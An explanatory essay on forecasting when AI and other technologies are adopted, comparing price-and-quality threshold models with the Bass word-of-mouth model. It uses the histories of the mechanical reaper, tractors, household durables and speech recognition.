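# Price and quality thresholds as forecasts of when AI is adopted

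## How a falling price becomes an adoption forecast

The diffusion of a technology, meaning the spread of its use among the people and organisations that could use it, usually takes years and often decades. The share of potential users who have adopted the technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and flattening once few non-users remain. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers explain this curve differently.

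Many economists explain when a technology is adopted by its costs and benefits. A person or firm takes it up once it is good enough and cheap enough for their purpose, so adoption dates vary with the purpose. This seems to offer a way to forecast adoption. Prices are often public, tests measure quality, and both tend to follow steady trends, so a forecaster can extend the trends until they meet users' needs and predict mass adoption at that date. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, derive S-curves of adoption directly from falling prices, with solar power, electric vehicles and AI as their motivating cases.

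Marketing researchers have mostly preferred to explain adoption by imitation, in which people adopt because earlier adopters spread the word. Their best-known model doesn't include price, yet it fits many of the same adoption curves.

### Four dates

A forecast of when AI will "do" some job can refer to any of four dates, two of which are capability arrival and the crossing. For example, a program might read paper invoices and enter them into a firm's accounts. Capability arrival is the date when any system can first do this task to a stated standard, such as when a laboratory's program makes no more errors than a trained clerk. The crossing is the date when the program meets a particular user's quality threshold (the lowest quality the user will accept) and cost threshold (the highest full cost at which the user still gains by switching). An insurer with two million invoices a year may cross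 long before a wholesaler with five thousand.

Adoption is the share of potential users who use the program at all, so an adoption date needs a percentage, such as the year in which half of all firms use it. Societal effects, such as a fall in the number of accounts clerks, depend on both adoption and intensity of use, which is how much of the relevant work adopters do with the technology. A firm that uses the program for one invoice in fifty is an adopter, but its clerks' work would hardly change.

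The economist Paul David thought that policymakers tended to consider only the early dates. His *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* cites a 1985 report by a US presidential commission whose summary of technology recommendations contained neither "diffusion" nor "adoption". Yet according to Hall's *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), an innovation's contribution to growth and welfare depends largely on how fast and in what way it spreads.

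### The threshold model

A threshold model turns the economists' explanation into a formula. David first used one in 1966 to explain when American farmers bought mechanical reapers, as he recalls in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003). He wrote up the general theory in 1969, but no journal published it until 2025, when it appeared as *A contribution to the theory of diffusion*.

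Suppose user i would gain b_i dollars a year from the technology, and that using it costs everyone C(t) dollars a year at time t. User i adopts when b_i is greater than C(t). C has to be the full cost, which for an AI agent means the cost per accepted result, with failed attempts and checking included. Gains differ because users differ in size, wages, borrowing terms and the make-up of their work. If the logarithms of the gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of users who have adopted is

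A(t) = Φ( (ln B − ln C(t)) / σ )

Here B is the median gain, σ measures how widely gains vary, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula counts the users whose gain exceeds the current cost.

A smooth fall in price produces an S-curve because the distribution of users' gains is bell-shaped. If cost drops by the same percentage every year, its logarithm drops by the same amount, so the adoption threshold moves down through the distribution at a constant speed. It first passes through the thin tail of users with very large gains, and few adopt. Adoption speeds up as the threshold passes through the middle, where most users are. It slows again when the threshold reaches the tail of users with very little to gain, even though the price is still falling at the same rate.

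In an invented example, the invoice program costs $1m a year at launch, the median firm gains $100,000 a year from it, and σ is 1.5. About two thirds of firms then gain between $22,000 and $450,000 a year.

| Share of firms adopting | Yearly cost at which this happens | Years, if cost halves every year | Years, if cost falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $684,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | $100,000 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
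| 90% | $14,600 | 6.1 | 18.9 |

About 6% of firms adopt on the first day, because the program is worth more to them than its initial $1m cost. As the cost halves each year, the share rises to 14%, 27%, 44%, 62%, 78% and 89% over the next six years. The largest yearly increase, 18 percentage points, comes in the fourth year, when the cost falls below the median firm's gain.

If g is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost (0.69 for halving, 0.22 for a 20% fall), the date of 50% adoption is ln(C(0)/B)/g, and the time from 10% to 90% is about 2.56σ/g. A forecaster therefore needs the median gain, B, and the spread of gains, σ, as well as the price trend. An error in the median gain shifts the forecast date more when prices fall slowly. If a forecaster overestimates B by a factor of two, the forecast will be one year too early if cost halves yearly, and about three years too early if it falls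 20% a year.

The result does not require gains to be normally distributed. David (2003) showed that if gains follow a slightly different bell-like distribution, the log-logistic, and the threshold falls exponentially, adoption follows an exact logistic curve, the standard S-curve. Narayanan and Pace derive the same curve from consumer theory, with buyers splitting their spending between an old and a new good. The steepness of their curve is the rate of price decline multiplied by the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch when relative prices change.

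The simplest threshold model assumes that users buy as soon as they would gain, which is wrong for anything they must pay for up front. In *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, a study of British engineering firms, Karshenas and Stoneman separate whether buying is profitable from whether it is better than waiting. Suppose the invoice program is a machine that costs $1m, interest is 10%, and everyone expects the price to fall 20% a year. A firm that would gain $200,000 a year indefinitely would profit by buying now. But waiting a year would lose it $200,000 and save it $300,000, made up of $100,000 in interest and the $200,000 price cut. The firm does better to wait until the price is near $667,000, almost two years later. So even perfectly informed users may adopt well after buying becomes profitable, and expectations of rapid progress lengthen the delay. A subscription that users can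 cancel removes most of the reason to wait, unless installation is costly.

### Quality as a second threshold

A forecast can account for quality by adjusting the price for it. In an AI example, Narayanan and Pace hold the money price of an AI-made product constant, let its quality rise with the computing power behind it, and treat the improvement as a fall in the quality-adjusted price. They note that this adjusted price does not necessarily fall as fast as a model's measured error, since scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) improve at their own rates.

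A more basic difficulty is that, in a quality-adjusted price, a low enough price makes up for any defect, but many users do not behave that way. A finance department will not accept a program that sends one payment in five to the wrong supplier, even if it is free, because finding the errors takes longer than entering the invoices by hand. For such a user, quality is a separate condition, and the crossing happens on the later of two dates: when quality becomes sufficient and when cost becomes low enough.

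A quality threshold changes the shape of the forecast as well as its date. Suppose the invoice program's cost halves yearly, all firms demand the same accuracy, and the program reaches it in year five. Nobody adopts it before then. By that point 78% of firms have already passed their cost threshold, and all of them cross at once. If firms instead differ in the accuracy they demand, and demand is unrelated to gain, the shares multiply, so when half find the program cheap enough and half find it good enough, a quarter have crossed. The share is smaller still if the firms with the most to gain are also the strictest, as they may well be where errors are expensive. A forecast based on price alone therefore gives the earliest date a user could cross, and the true date may be much later.

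### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass proposed that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. His paper, *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested the idea on eleven consumer durables and reported that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well on historical data.

The model describes the chance that someone who has not yet bought will do so now. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, write it as the sum of two parts. One part, p, is constant and stands for people who buy without regard to others, because of advertising, for example. The other part is q multiplied by the share who have already bought, F(t), and stands for word of mouth. With f(t) for the rate of new adoption,

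f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + q·F(t)

and, starting from no adopters, the solution is

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t)]

When q is larger than p, sales climb to a peak and then decline, so F(t) is an S-curve. Sales start slowly because there are few adopters to spread the word, and they fall later because hardly anyone is left to persuade. When p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch, as with blockbuster films.

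An online marketing reference, *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, gives average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03 per year and of q between 0.38 and 0.53 per year. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, 10% of the eventual market has adopted after 2.3 years, 50% after 6.6 and 90% after 11.8. Lowering p to 0.0007 while keeping q at 0.38 increases the time to reach 10% from 2.3 years to almost eleven.

A forecaster needs p and q before the product has a sales record. Lilien and colleagues recommend at least four observations of sales to estimate the model, but they admit that by then a firm has already made its main investment decisions. The usual alternative is to borrow p and q from a similar product. This biases the forecast, because most of the available records describe products that succeeded, so the forecast will be favourable for nearly any product. Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman (2022), in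 *Adoption of Innovations*, see a deeper limitation in the Bass model, which describes the rate of purchase statistically but doesn't represent users weighing gains against costs. They still regard imitation and threshold models as complements. In their view, the Bass model is convenient where only aggregate sales data exist, and threshold models better explain why particular users adopt at different times.

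### Telling the two models apart

A falling price and word of mouth can produce almost the same S-curve. The invoice firms, with their median gain of $100,000 and σ of 1.5, would adopt on the same dates as in the Bass example with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 if the cost fell about 36% a year up to the halfway point and about 31% a year after it. Adoption figures alone therefore can't show whether users adopted because the price fell by about a third each year or because they heard about the program from one another while the price stayed the same.

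In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2006), the economist H. Peyton Young makes the general point that a threshold model driven by an outside trend combines two rising functions, the distribution of thresholds and the path of the trend. Any rising curve can be split into two such functions in many ways, so Young concludes that the model has "no predictive power" without separate knowledge of them. Even if the threshold model is correct, different inputs can produce the same curve. A market with a median gain of $316,000, a σ of 0.75 and a cost that starts at $1m and falls 29% a year has exactly the same adoption curve as the invoice market with cost halving yearly.

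Adding price to the Bass model does not help much when the price trend is steady. In the generalised version that Lilien and colleagues describe, a price cut speeds up adoption by a factor that depends on the percentage change. A constant percentage fall multiplies p and q by the same constant every year, which gives an ordinary Bass curve with larger coefficients, so the price effect can't be detected from the fit.

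The choice of model also affects how one interprets a steep adoption curve. Edwin Mansfield, who explained the logistic curve by word of mouth in the 1960s, took steepness as a sign of an innovation's profitability. In David's threshold model (2003), steepness is the speed at which the threshold falls multiplied by a measure of how alike users are, so it doesn't indicate profitability.

Young does find partial "footprints" in adoption data. One is the yearly rate at which remaining non-users adopt, divided by the share who have already adopted. In any Bass-type contagion model, this ratio must keep falling, however much people differ. In the invoice example, it falls until half of firms have adopted and then rises, so perfect data would rule out this kind of contagion. But the rise comes late for a forecaster and is small enough for ordinary noise in the data to hide.

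Prices, especially irregular changes in them, are better evidence than the adoption curve for distinguishing a threshold model from a Bass model. If the price stalls for three years, adoption also stalls in a pure threshold model, but continues through word of mouth in a Bass model without prices. Price differences between regions also help distinguish the models.

The order in which users adopt is just as informative. In a threshold model the users with the largest gains come first, whereas in the simple Bass model early adopters are a representative sample of everyone. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, turns this into a test that needs only totals. If gain is proportional to use, average use per adopter should fall over time under the threshold model and stay constant under contagion. The expected fall can be large. In the invoice example the average gain per adopter is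 about $1.8m when 10% of firms have adopted, $575,000 at 50% and $340,000 at 90%. (With gains this unequal, the first tenth of firms account for more than half of all the gain there is to be had.)

The test is less clean when a technology becomes more useful as others join, as the telephone did. Cabral shows that average use can then rise at first under either model. In the US, pages per fax machine rose and then fell, as a threshold model with strong network effects implies. But cheaper machines probably also meant fewer people sharing each one, in which case use per person may have kept rising, as contagion implies. Ryan and Tucker (2012), in *Heterogeneity and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption*, could separate network effects from differences between users because they had more detailed records, which showed how employees of a multinational firm used a video-calling system after adopting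 it. The users differed considerably in both their adoption costs and their network benefits.

Studies with data on individual firms tend to find both mechanisms. Karshenas and Stoneman analysed the spread of computer-controlled machine tools through British engineering and found strong evidence that adoption depended on firms' own characteristics and on learning that grew with the number of users. They found little sign that firms were racing to be early or that each adoption made the next less profitable. But Heiman and colleagues cite work by Van den Bulte and Lilien in which word of mouth mattered much less once the analysis accounted for marketing expenditure. It seems reasonable to use the threshold model to estimate who could gain and when, and to expect some delay from ignorance and habit.

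### Four questions for a threshold forecast

Any particular technology can test the model's predictions of who adopts first, the date of adoption, its speed and its final extent. Predicting who adopts first requires only a ranking of users by gain, so it is the easiest to get right, and it is also where imitation models differ most. Predicting the date requires the level of the gains, the full cost and the quality users insist on. The speed depends on the spread of gains relative to the pace of the price fall. Predicting the final extent requires knowing where the cost stops falling. If the invoice program never gets below $50,000 a year, adoption ends at 68%, even though every remaining firm is fully informed and acting sensibly.

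The answers are informative only if users' gains are estimated from data other than the adoption curve, such as wages, farm sizes or work volumes, because a σ and a B chosen afterwards to fit the curve will always fit it.

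## Reapers, tractors and household goods

Farm machinery is a good source of such data. Nineteenth-century census takers recorded farm sizes, and sales ledgers and newspapers preserve machine prices and wages from the years when farmers were still deciding whether to buy. Since the 1960s, economic historians have used these records to argue about the mechanical reaper in particular.

### The reaper threshold

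A reaper is a horse-drawn machine that cuts wheat, oats and other small grains. Before reapers, farmhands cut grain with a cradle, a scythe with a frame to catch the stalks. The harvest lasted only a few weeks, so the number of workers a farmer could hire limited how much grain it made sense to sow.

Obed Hussey sold his first reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented a rival machine in 1834, but few farmers bought one over the next twenty years. Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, counts two sales by the McCormick family in 1840, 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859. The traditional explanation for the boom is the Crimean War of the mid-1850s, which limited Russian grain exports and drove up the price of wheat.

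David offered a different explanation in his 1966 study. A reaper costs its owner about the same each year whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, whereas the wages it saves grow with every acre. So there is a farm size above which it pays. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's threshold in a form equivalent to

S = c / (L·w), where c = (d + 0.5r)·P

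Here S is the threshold in acres of grain, L is the number of days of labour the machine saves on each acre, and w is the daily wage. The yearly cost of the machine, c, depends on its price P, the share of its value that it loses each year, d, and the interest rate, r. (The interest rate is halved because, over the machine's life, the farmer has on average about half the price tied up in it.)

Canadian-made reapers cost about $130. A reaper that lasted ten years cost $16.90 a year at 6% interest. If it cut wages by 40 cents an acre, it saved money on any farm with more than 42 acres of grain. If higher wages raised the saving to 50 cents an acre, the threshold would fall to 34 acres, even with the same machine at the same price.

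According to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an unsigned student paper, David put the threshold in the Midwest at about 46 acres at the start of the 1850s. From 1849 to 1853 the threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage, and over the next four years the gap shrank to five acres. Farms grew as grain production shifted west, and the threshold fell because railway builders competed for labour, which raised wages relative to the price of reapers. David thought the fall in the threshold mattered more.

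Wheat prices enter the formula only through the acreage that farmers chose to sow, but they may also have affected when farmers bought reapers. According to the student paper's calculations, a reaper cost as much as about 200 bushels of wheat in 1851 and 80 bushels in 1854. McCormick's sales in Pennsylvania, Virginia and Maryland rose from 105 in 1852 to 466 in 1854, then fell to 209 in 1858. A threshold based on wages and machine prices would not by itself explain why sales more than halved. Good harvest income may simply have given farmers the cash to buy, since McCormick usually wanted at least $50 down.

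David's calculation passes one test of a threshold forecast, because he could obtain its inputs, which were prices, wages and acreages, without using reaper sales. But he made it more than a century after the boom, knowing the date he had to explain, and several of the inputs were open to question.

### How much the inputs matter

In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), Alan Olmstead questioned David's inputs, arguing that reapers before the 1870s typically lasted five years or less and that farmers paid much more for credit than David supposed. In 1860 a manufacturer called Manny sold a reaper for $135 in cash or $145 in three payments over six months, an implied interest rate of 29% a year.

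These two changes, a five-year life and 10% interest, raise the yearly cost in the example above from $16.90 to $32.50 and the threshold from 42 acres to 81. Olmstead wrote that his revisions more than doubled David's threshold. Lewis Jones, who defended David's approach in 1977, pointed out that the correct increase was about 93%. Olmstead accepted the correction in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979), but complained that Jones had concentrated on the least important of his three points and confused or ignored the rest.

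The exact percentage matters little to the historical dispute. It is more worrying for forecasters that reasonable estimates of the threshold could differ by a factor of almost two, even though the machine's price was in the newspapers. If machine costs fell by 5% a year relative to wages, an error of that size would shift the predicted date of adoption by about thirteen years. The revised threshold also makes David's explanation less plausible. By that threshold, a reaper in the early 1850s was profitable only on farms with almost 90 acres of grain, more than three times the average, yet within a few years farmers were buying thousands of them.

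### Sharing a machine

Part of the answer is that one reaper could serve several farms. Olmstead took random samples from the McCormick company's sales ledgers and found that two or more people had bought the machine jointly in 24% of sales in 1854 and 23% in 1859. These figures exclude sales in which the second name was only a financial backer. For some agents in Wisconsin, Illinois and Iowa, the share was close to 40%.

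Farmers also hired reapers from one another, at 50 to 75 cents an acre according to an observer in 1852. According to an 1849 McCormick advertisement, many buyers had earned back the price in a year by harvesting for neighbours, and a customer quoted in an 1861 circular had used a Manny machine on about fifteen other farms. Advertisers had reason to exaggerate, but farmers' diaries from the period also describe sharing.

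By sharing a reaper, two farms with 25 acres of grain each could pass David's threshold of 46 acres for the early 1850s. Even a threshold of 90 acres required only four such farms, and by Pomfret's estimate one reaper could cut about 110 acres in a season. A farmer who hired a reaper by the acre faced no minimum size, much as a small firm can now use a costly AI model through a shared online service. The minimum acreage applied instead to the machine, whose owner had to find enough customers within reach during the same few weeks.

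If the threshold had applied to each farm separately, the largest farms should have bought reapers first. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) uses a much larger set of records on early buyers and finds surprisingly many small farmers among them. It concludes that local markets in reaping services and cooperation between neighbours sped up adoption. This finding is stronger evidence against the farm-by-farm threshold than any argument over interest rates, because who adopts first is the easiest thing for a threshold model to predict. Costs and benefits may still have mattered, since neighbours who bought a reaper together were presumably also comparing its price with the wages it saved.

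Sharing a reaper was easier in some places than in others. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (Pomfret, 1976) reports that neither Pomfret's own research nor his discussions with other historians had turned up evidence of shared reapers in Canada comparable to Olmstead's. His samples of farms from three counties suggested that farmers who might have cooperated seldom had adjacent land. The ground was also more irregular than in the Midwest, so moving a cumbersome machine between farms was probably expensive. In his thesis, Pomfret admitted that the case against sharing was "far from proven". A forecaster in 1850 would have needed to know about these local conditions as well as farm sizes and prices.

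### Better reapers

Olmstead's other main objection was that David had treated the reaper as essentially the same machine from 1833 to the 1870s. Some early users complained that Hussey's reaper left too long a stubble and clogged in damp grain, and McCormick later admitted that the two machines he sold in 1840 were not very useful. It is therefore hard to date when the capability arrived, because a machine could cut grain in a demonstration by the early 1830s, but one that could reliably get through a whole harvest came later.

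Manufacturers kept changing the reaper's design after McCormick's invention of 1831. Rhodes traces the idea that the reaper was complete from the start partly to the McCormick company's advertising, which for decades credited everything to that invention. Manufacturers made the machines easier to pull, which mattered to farmers who owned only one team of horses, and in the late 1850s one maker introduced a cutting bar that moved independently and so broke less often. The largest saving in labour came from the self-raking reaper, which needed only a driver. Earlier models also needed a second worker to rake the cut grain off the platform. McCormick began making self-rakers in 1861, and by 1864 they were two thirds of his output.

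In the threshold formula, a self-raker increases L, the labour saved per acre, so a smaller farm can justify the machine at the same price. Pomfret tried to measure how much this contributed to adoption in Ontario. David had compared the threshold with the average farm size, which doesn't show how many farms are above it, so Pomfret used the whole distribution of farm sizes.

His first estimate counted Ontario farms by census size class. It gave fewer than 3,404 farms above the threshold in 1850, fewer than 5,027 in 1860, and between 7,574 and 41,558 in 1870. Judging by the output of the implement industry, the actual number of reapers was probably tiny in 1850 and below 5,000 in 1860. The 1871 census recorded 36,874 reapers and mowers. To get a single figure for each year, he fitted a lognormal distribution to the farm sizes, with many small farms and a long tail of large ones. These estimates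 followed an S-curve.

As in the invoice example, adoption speeds up as the threshold nears the level where most users are. On Pomfret's fitted curve for 1870, lowering the threshold from 44 acres to 34 would raise the share of farms above it from about 4% to 10%. Lowering it by another ten acres would raise the share to 26%.

Pomfret then calculated how many reapers the model would predict if one input had stayed at its earlier level. He found that improvements in design were the most important cause of adoption, followed by growth in grain acreage per farm, then wages and machine prices. David had reached the opposite conclusion about farm size and prices, and Pomfret attributed this to David's use of the average. David could not have found a large role for design because he had assumed that it did not change.

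The agreement with the census is only modest support for Pomfret's estimates. He had one firm figure to match, for 1871, and it includes some machines that could only mow hay. He assumed that grain land had the same distribution as farmland in general. He also used an interest rate of 6% without any Canadian evidence for it, and a rate of 5% would have moved his 1870 estimate from below the census figure to above it. His ranking of causes is better supported than his estimated level of adoption, because the ranking did not change when he tried other plausible parameters for the farm-size curve. But a symmetrical distribution, instead of a skewed one, would have given different results.

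### Tractors and the price fall that did little

Tractor adoption is harder to forecast from prices. The tractor's real price fell sharply between 1910 and 1920, rose somewhat in the 1930s, and in the 1940s and 1950s was about the same as in the 1920s. Price was not decisive, because American farmers bought tractors more slowly in the 1920s than after 1940 and kept their horses. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. A forecast based on the price of tractors in 1920 would have put mass adoption about twenty years too early.

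Many economists thought this delay meant that something had held farmers back. Sally Clarke calculated in 1991 that a tractor was profitable on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres in 1929, yet only about half of those farms had one. She attributed the gap to a shortage of cash and credit, which government relief eased in the 1930s.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, showed that the delay could have arisen without any such obstacle. Farmers in their model have full information and can rent machines, horses and land as needed, so no farm is too small for a tractor. Each year they choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses and labour. Given actual prices, wages, interest rates and running costs from 1910 to 1960, the model reproduced the slow start and later surge in tractor numbers.

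Farmers were slow to adopt tractors partly because early models were lower in quality. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated the value of tractors' features from the prices of different models, and their index of quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. The average tractor cost slightly more in real terms in 1955 than in 1920, but it did much more work. A price series that treats a 1920 tractor and a 1950 tractor as the same good therefore makes early adoption look much slower than it should have been.

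Quality improvements alone do not explain the timing of the tractor boom. An earlier quality-adjusted price series had fallen steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little after that, so on this measure too the boom came long after the main fall in price. The cost of farming with horses changed later. It took a lot of labour, and real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses remained competitive while labour was cheap. In terms of the threshold model, the cost of tractors had already dropped, but farmers' gains from switching had not yet risen.

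The size of the wage effect depends on how easily farmers could replace one input with another. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between the work of tractors and horses, which makes them close substitutes. The elasticity was 1.7 between tractors and labour, against 1.1 between horses and labour. So when wages rose, farmers could replace labour more easily with tractors than with horses, and they shifted towards tractors.

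They tested each cause by holding it constant in the model. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s than farmers actually had. With quality held at its 1910 level, the model predicted far too few tractors in every decade, especially after 1940. Holding the price of horses constant made hardly any difference, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of farming with one.

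Manuelli and Seshadri's model explains tractor adoption after the event. They chose some parameters so that the model would match the stocks of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960. They estimated the elasticities from the changing ratio of tractors to horses, which is closely related to the adoption curve they wanted to explain. They also adjusted farm productivity each year to make output match the record, so it is not surprising that the curve fits well between the two end dates. The predictions for farm employment and land prices are better evidence because matching them was not the aim. Their correlations with the data were 0.73 and 0.67. However, horses disappear much faster after 1940 in the model than they did in reality.

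The result weakens the claim that slow adoption proves farmers were ignorant, short of credit or irrational. It is much less useful for forecasting, because someone using the same model in 1920 would have needed to foresee the collapse of wages in the Depression, their doubling in the 1940s and thirty years of improvements in tractors.

### A quality threshold in the corn fields

A national index of quality also hides a large difference between farms. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, notes that early tractors were useless for some of the main work on a corn farm. Corn and cotton grow in rows, and farmers have to drive between the rows during the season to kill weeds. Ford introduced the Fordson in 1917, and by the early 1920s it made up about three quarters of American tractor sales. But it sat too low and had its wheels in the wrong place, so it crushed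 the plants. Gross concludes that such tractors could not have replaced horses on these farms at any price.

According to a 1922 study, tractors of this type could do 77% of the field work for common grains but only 38% for row crops. A corn farmer still needed four to six horses for the remaining work, and five or six were enough to run the whole farm without a tractor. Buying a tractor therefore automated over a third of the work but saved almost no horses, and so removed hardly any of the old cost. In the six Corn Belt states, only about 6% of farms had a tractor at that time.

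In 1925 International Harvester introduced the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and adjustable wheels that could plough, cultivate and harvest in both kinds of crop. Competitors copied it. Fixed-wheel tractors made up 96% of the tractors the four main manufacturers built from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose models made up more than 85% from 1933 to 1940.

Gross used county census data to check whether adoption followed this change. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percent of farmland in wheat. The increase was unrelated to the amount of corn. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and corn counties caught up. Hay-growing counties followed in the 1940s. These results held after he allowed for farm size, local wages, credit, dealers and government relief. He also notes that North and South Dakota led tractor adoption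 in the 1920s even though they had some of the worst farm finances in the country, which counts against credit as the main explanation.

This evidence is stronger than a good fit to the national curve. Clarke's explanation based on credit shortages, Manuelli and Seshadri's based on wages, and Gross's based on crops all imply slow growth followed by a surge, but only Gross's implies that wheat counties would adopt before corn counties. Wages and quality could still have set the pace of adoption within each group of farms.

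In 1922 one writer described the tractor market in the Corn Belt as hardly scratched and called a tractor that could do every job the logical solution. This forecast was right about which farmers would buy and what they were waiting for, but it had no date, and a date would have been difficult to predict. An International Harvester engineer recalled that around 1919 nobody had much idea how to start building such a machine. Ford had no project to build one, and International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding theirs, which survived only because the company's president had set some money aside.

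Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as fast in corn regions as in wheat regions, the Midwest would have had about 26% more of them in 1930. When tractors crossed the adoption threshold for corn farmers depended on an engineering breakthrough whose timing nobody could have predicted from tractor prices.

### The takeoff of household goods

Forecasters of consumer products, by contrast, can look for regularities across many products. The best-known attempt is *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, who studied when sales of new household durables first jumped, which they called the takeoff. Sales tended to stay low for years and then increase by an average of more than 400%. Standard diffusion models such as Bass's describe smooth growth, and researchers often fitted them only to data from the takeoff onwards.

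Golder and Tellis needed a rule to distinguish a takeoff from an ordinary good year. Doubling sales is easier for a product that sells a thousand units than for one that sells a million, so they drew a curve showing how much growth counts as a takeoff at each level of sales. The takeoff is the first year in which a product's growth crosses that curve. The rule identified the right year for more than 90% of their products.

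For 16 kinds of product launched after the Second World War, sales took off on average six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its original level and 1.7% of potential buyers owned one. Products launched before the war had taken 18 years. Many takeoffs happened near prices of $1,000, $500 or $100. This may be because many buyers set a round number as the most they will pay, so a small price cut past that number brings in a large group at once. But manufacturers also like round prices, which could partly explain the pattern.

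Individual products vary a lot around the averages. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the introductory period of low sales, from launch to takeoff, for 30 products. The table shows some of them.

| Product | Launch | Years to takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 1911 | 23 |
| Dishwasher | 1915 | 30 |
| Radio | 1919 | 4 |
| Home freezer | 1946 | 4 |
| Heat pump | 1954 | 22 |
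| Home microwave oven | 1970 | 6 |
| Personal computer | 1974 | 8 |
| Home video recorder | 1974 | 6 |
| Compact disc player | 1983 | 2 |

The personal computer shows how using the average as a rule can mislead. Its real price fell by about 20% a year, reaching 63% of the launch price after roughly two years. But sales did not take off until 1982, eight years after launch, when the price was about 17% of its original level. A forecaster using the 63% mark would have predicted the takeoff six years early.

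Besides averages, Golder and Tellis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product will take off in a given year if it has not yet done so. Price and market penetration were strongly related to that chance. The model predicted the date of takeoff with an average error of 1.9 years at launch and 1.2 years when predicting one year ahead.

An error of 1.9 years is small compared with the 23 years that vacuum cleaners took, but it is less impressive for modern products. Always guessing six years would have been off by sixteen years for the heat pump, but by 1.6 years on average for the other five post-war products in the table. Golder and Tellis report that their model greatly improved on the six-year average in their own sample. Such a model is useful mainly for identifying slow products in advance, and its average error does not show how well it does this.

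### Does a lower price cause takeoff?

Golder and Tellis warned that their explanatory variables suffered from endogeneity bias. Price may respond to the takeoff itself or to the events that cause it. Manufacturers cut prices when larger volumes reduce their costs, when they expect demand to grow, or when competitors arrive. Price and sales would then move together even if the price cut had persuaded few people to buy. Penetration has a similar problem because it is the sum of past sales.

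Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus proposed a different cause in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002). They argued that sales start low because the first versions of a product are primitive, and take off once new firms have entered the market and both the product and buyers' opinion of it have improved, whether or not the price has fallen. Across 30 consumer and industrial products launched in the United States over 150 years, the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than price or any other factor they considered. The link with quality is their interpretation of this result, and it fits the history of the tractor, where a better design opened the corn market and other manufacturers rushed to copy it.

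The number of firms is not an independent cause either, because firms enter markets they expect to grow. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal therefore modelled entry and price together. They found that entry pushed prices down, but that fewer firms entered markets where prices were falling rapidly. Since entry tends to bring takeoff forward, they concluded that rapid price cuts could delay it. Managers would draw the opposite advice from Golder and Tellis. Patent growth was an important cause of entry, and the presence of large firms was an important cause of price cuts. Turbojet engines became more expensive in the years before their takeoff, because they were improving so much.

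A forecaster who only wants the likely date of takeoff can use a falling price as an indicator, whatever the cause, as long as new products resemble the old ones. Estimating how much sooner takeoff would come if prices fell twice as fast requires knowing the causal effect, and these studies have conflicting findings even on its direction. Using the Golder and Tellis model at launch also requires a separate forecast of price, because price is one of the model's inputs.

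Golder and Tellis also calculated their errors on products whose takeoff dates they already knew. Their averages for price and penetration at takeoff, like the records used for Bass forecasts, describe only products that succeeded. *Predicting Sales Takeoff for Whirlpool's New Personal Valet* (Tellis, Golder and Foster, 2012) instead describes how the appliance maker Whirlpool used the takeoff model to guide its testing and launch of a completely new household appliance. The forecasters could not adjust the model to fit a sales record, because there was none. This is the only quantitative result on farm machines and household goods described above that began as a forecast, and it concerns a single product.

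## Speech recognition

Speech recognition software converts speech into text or into commands for a machine. Dictation software has become almost free since the 1990s, but most people still type. In the 1990s, price seemed a good way to forecast its adoption, because people speak much faster than they type and the software was getting cheaper every year. But as with the early tractors that crushed corn, a low price could not make up for poor quality. The quality users needed depended on how long they spent correcting mistakes.

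### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually report accuracy as word error rate (WER). They line up the software's transcript with a reference, which is a transcript that people have checked, and count the words that the software replaced (S), added (I) or left out (D). If the reference has N words, the formula, as Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives it, is

WER = (S + I + D) / N

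(Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests AI systems.) Sellers tend to describe a 5% word error rate as 95% accuracy.

Word error rate counts every mistake equally. If someone dictates "please send the second invoice to Anna today" and the software writes "please send a second invoice to Hannah", two of the eight words are wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 37.5%. Writing "a" for "the" does no harm, but because of the wrong name, the invoice could go to the wrong person.

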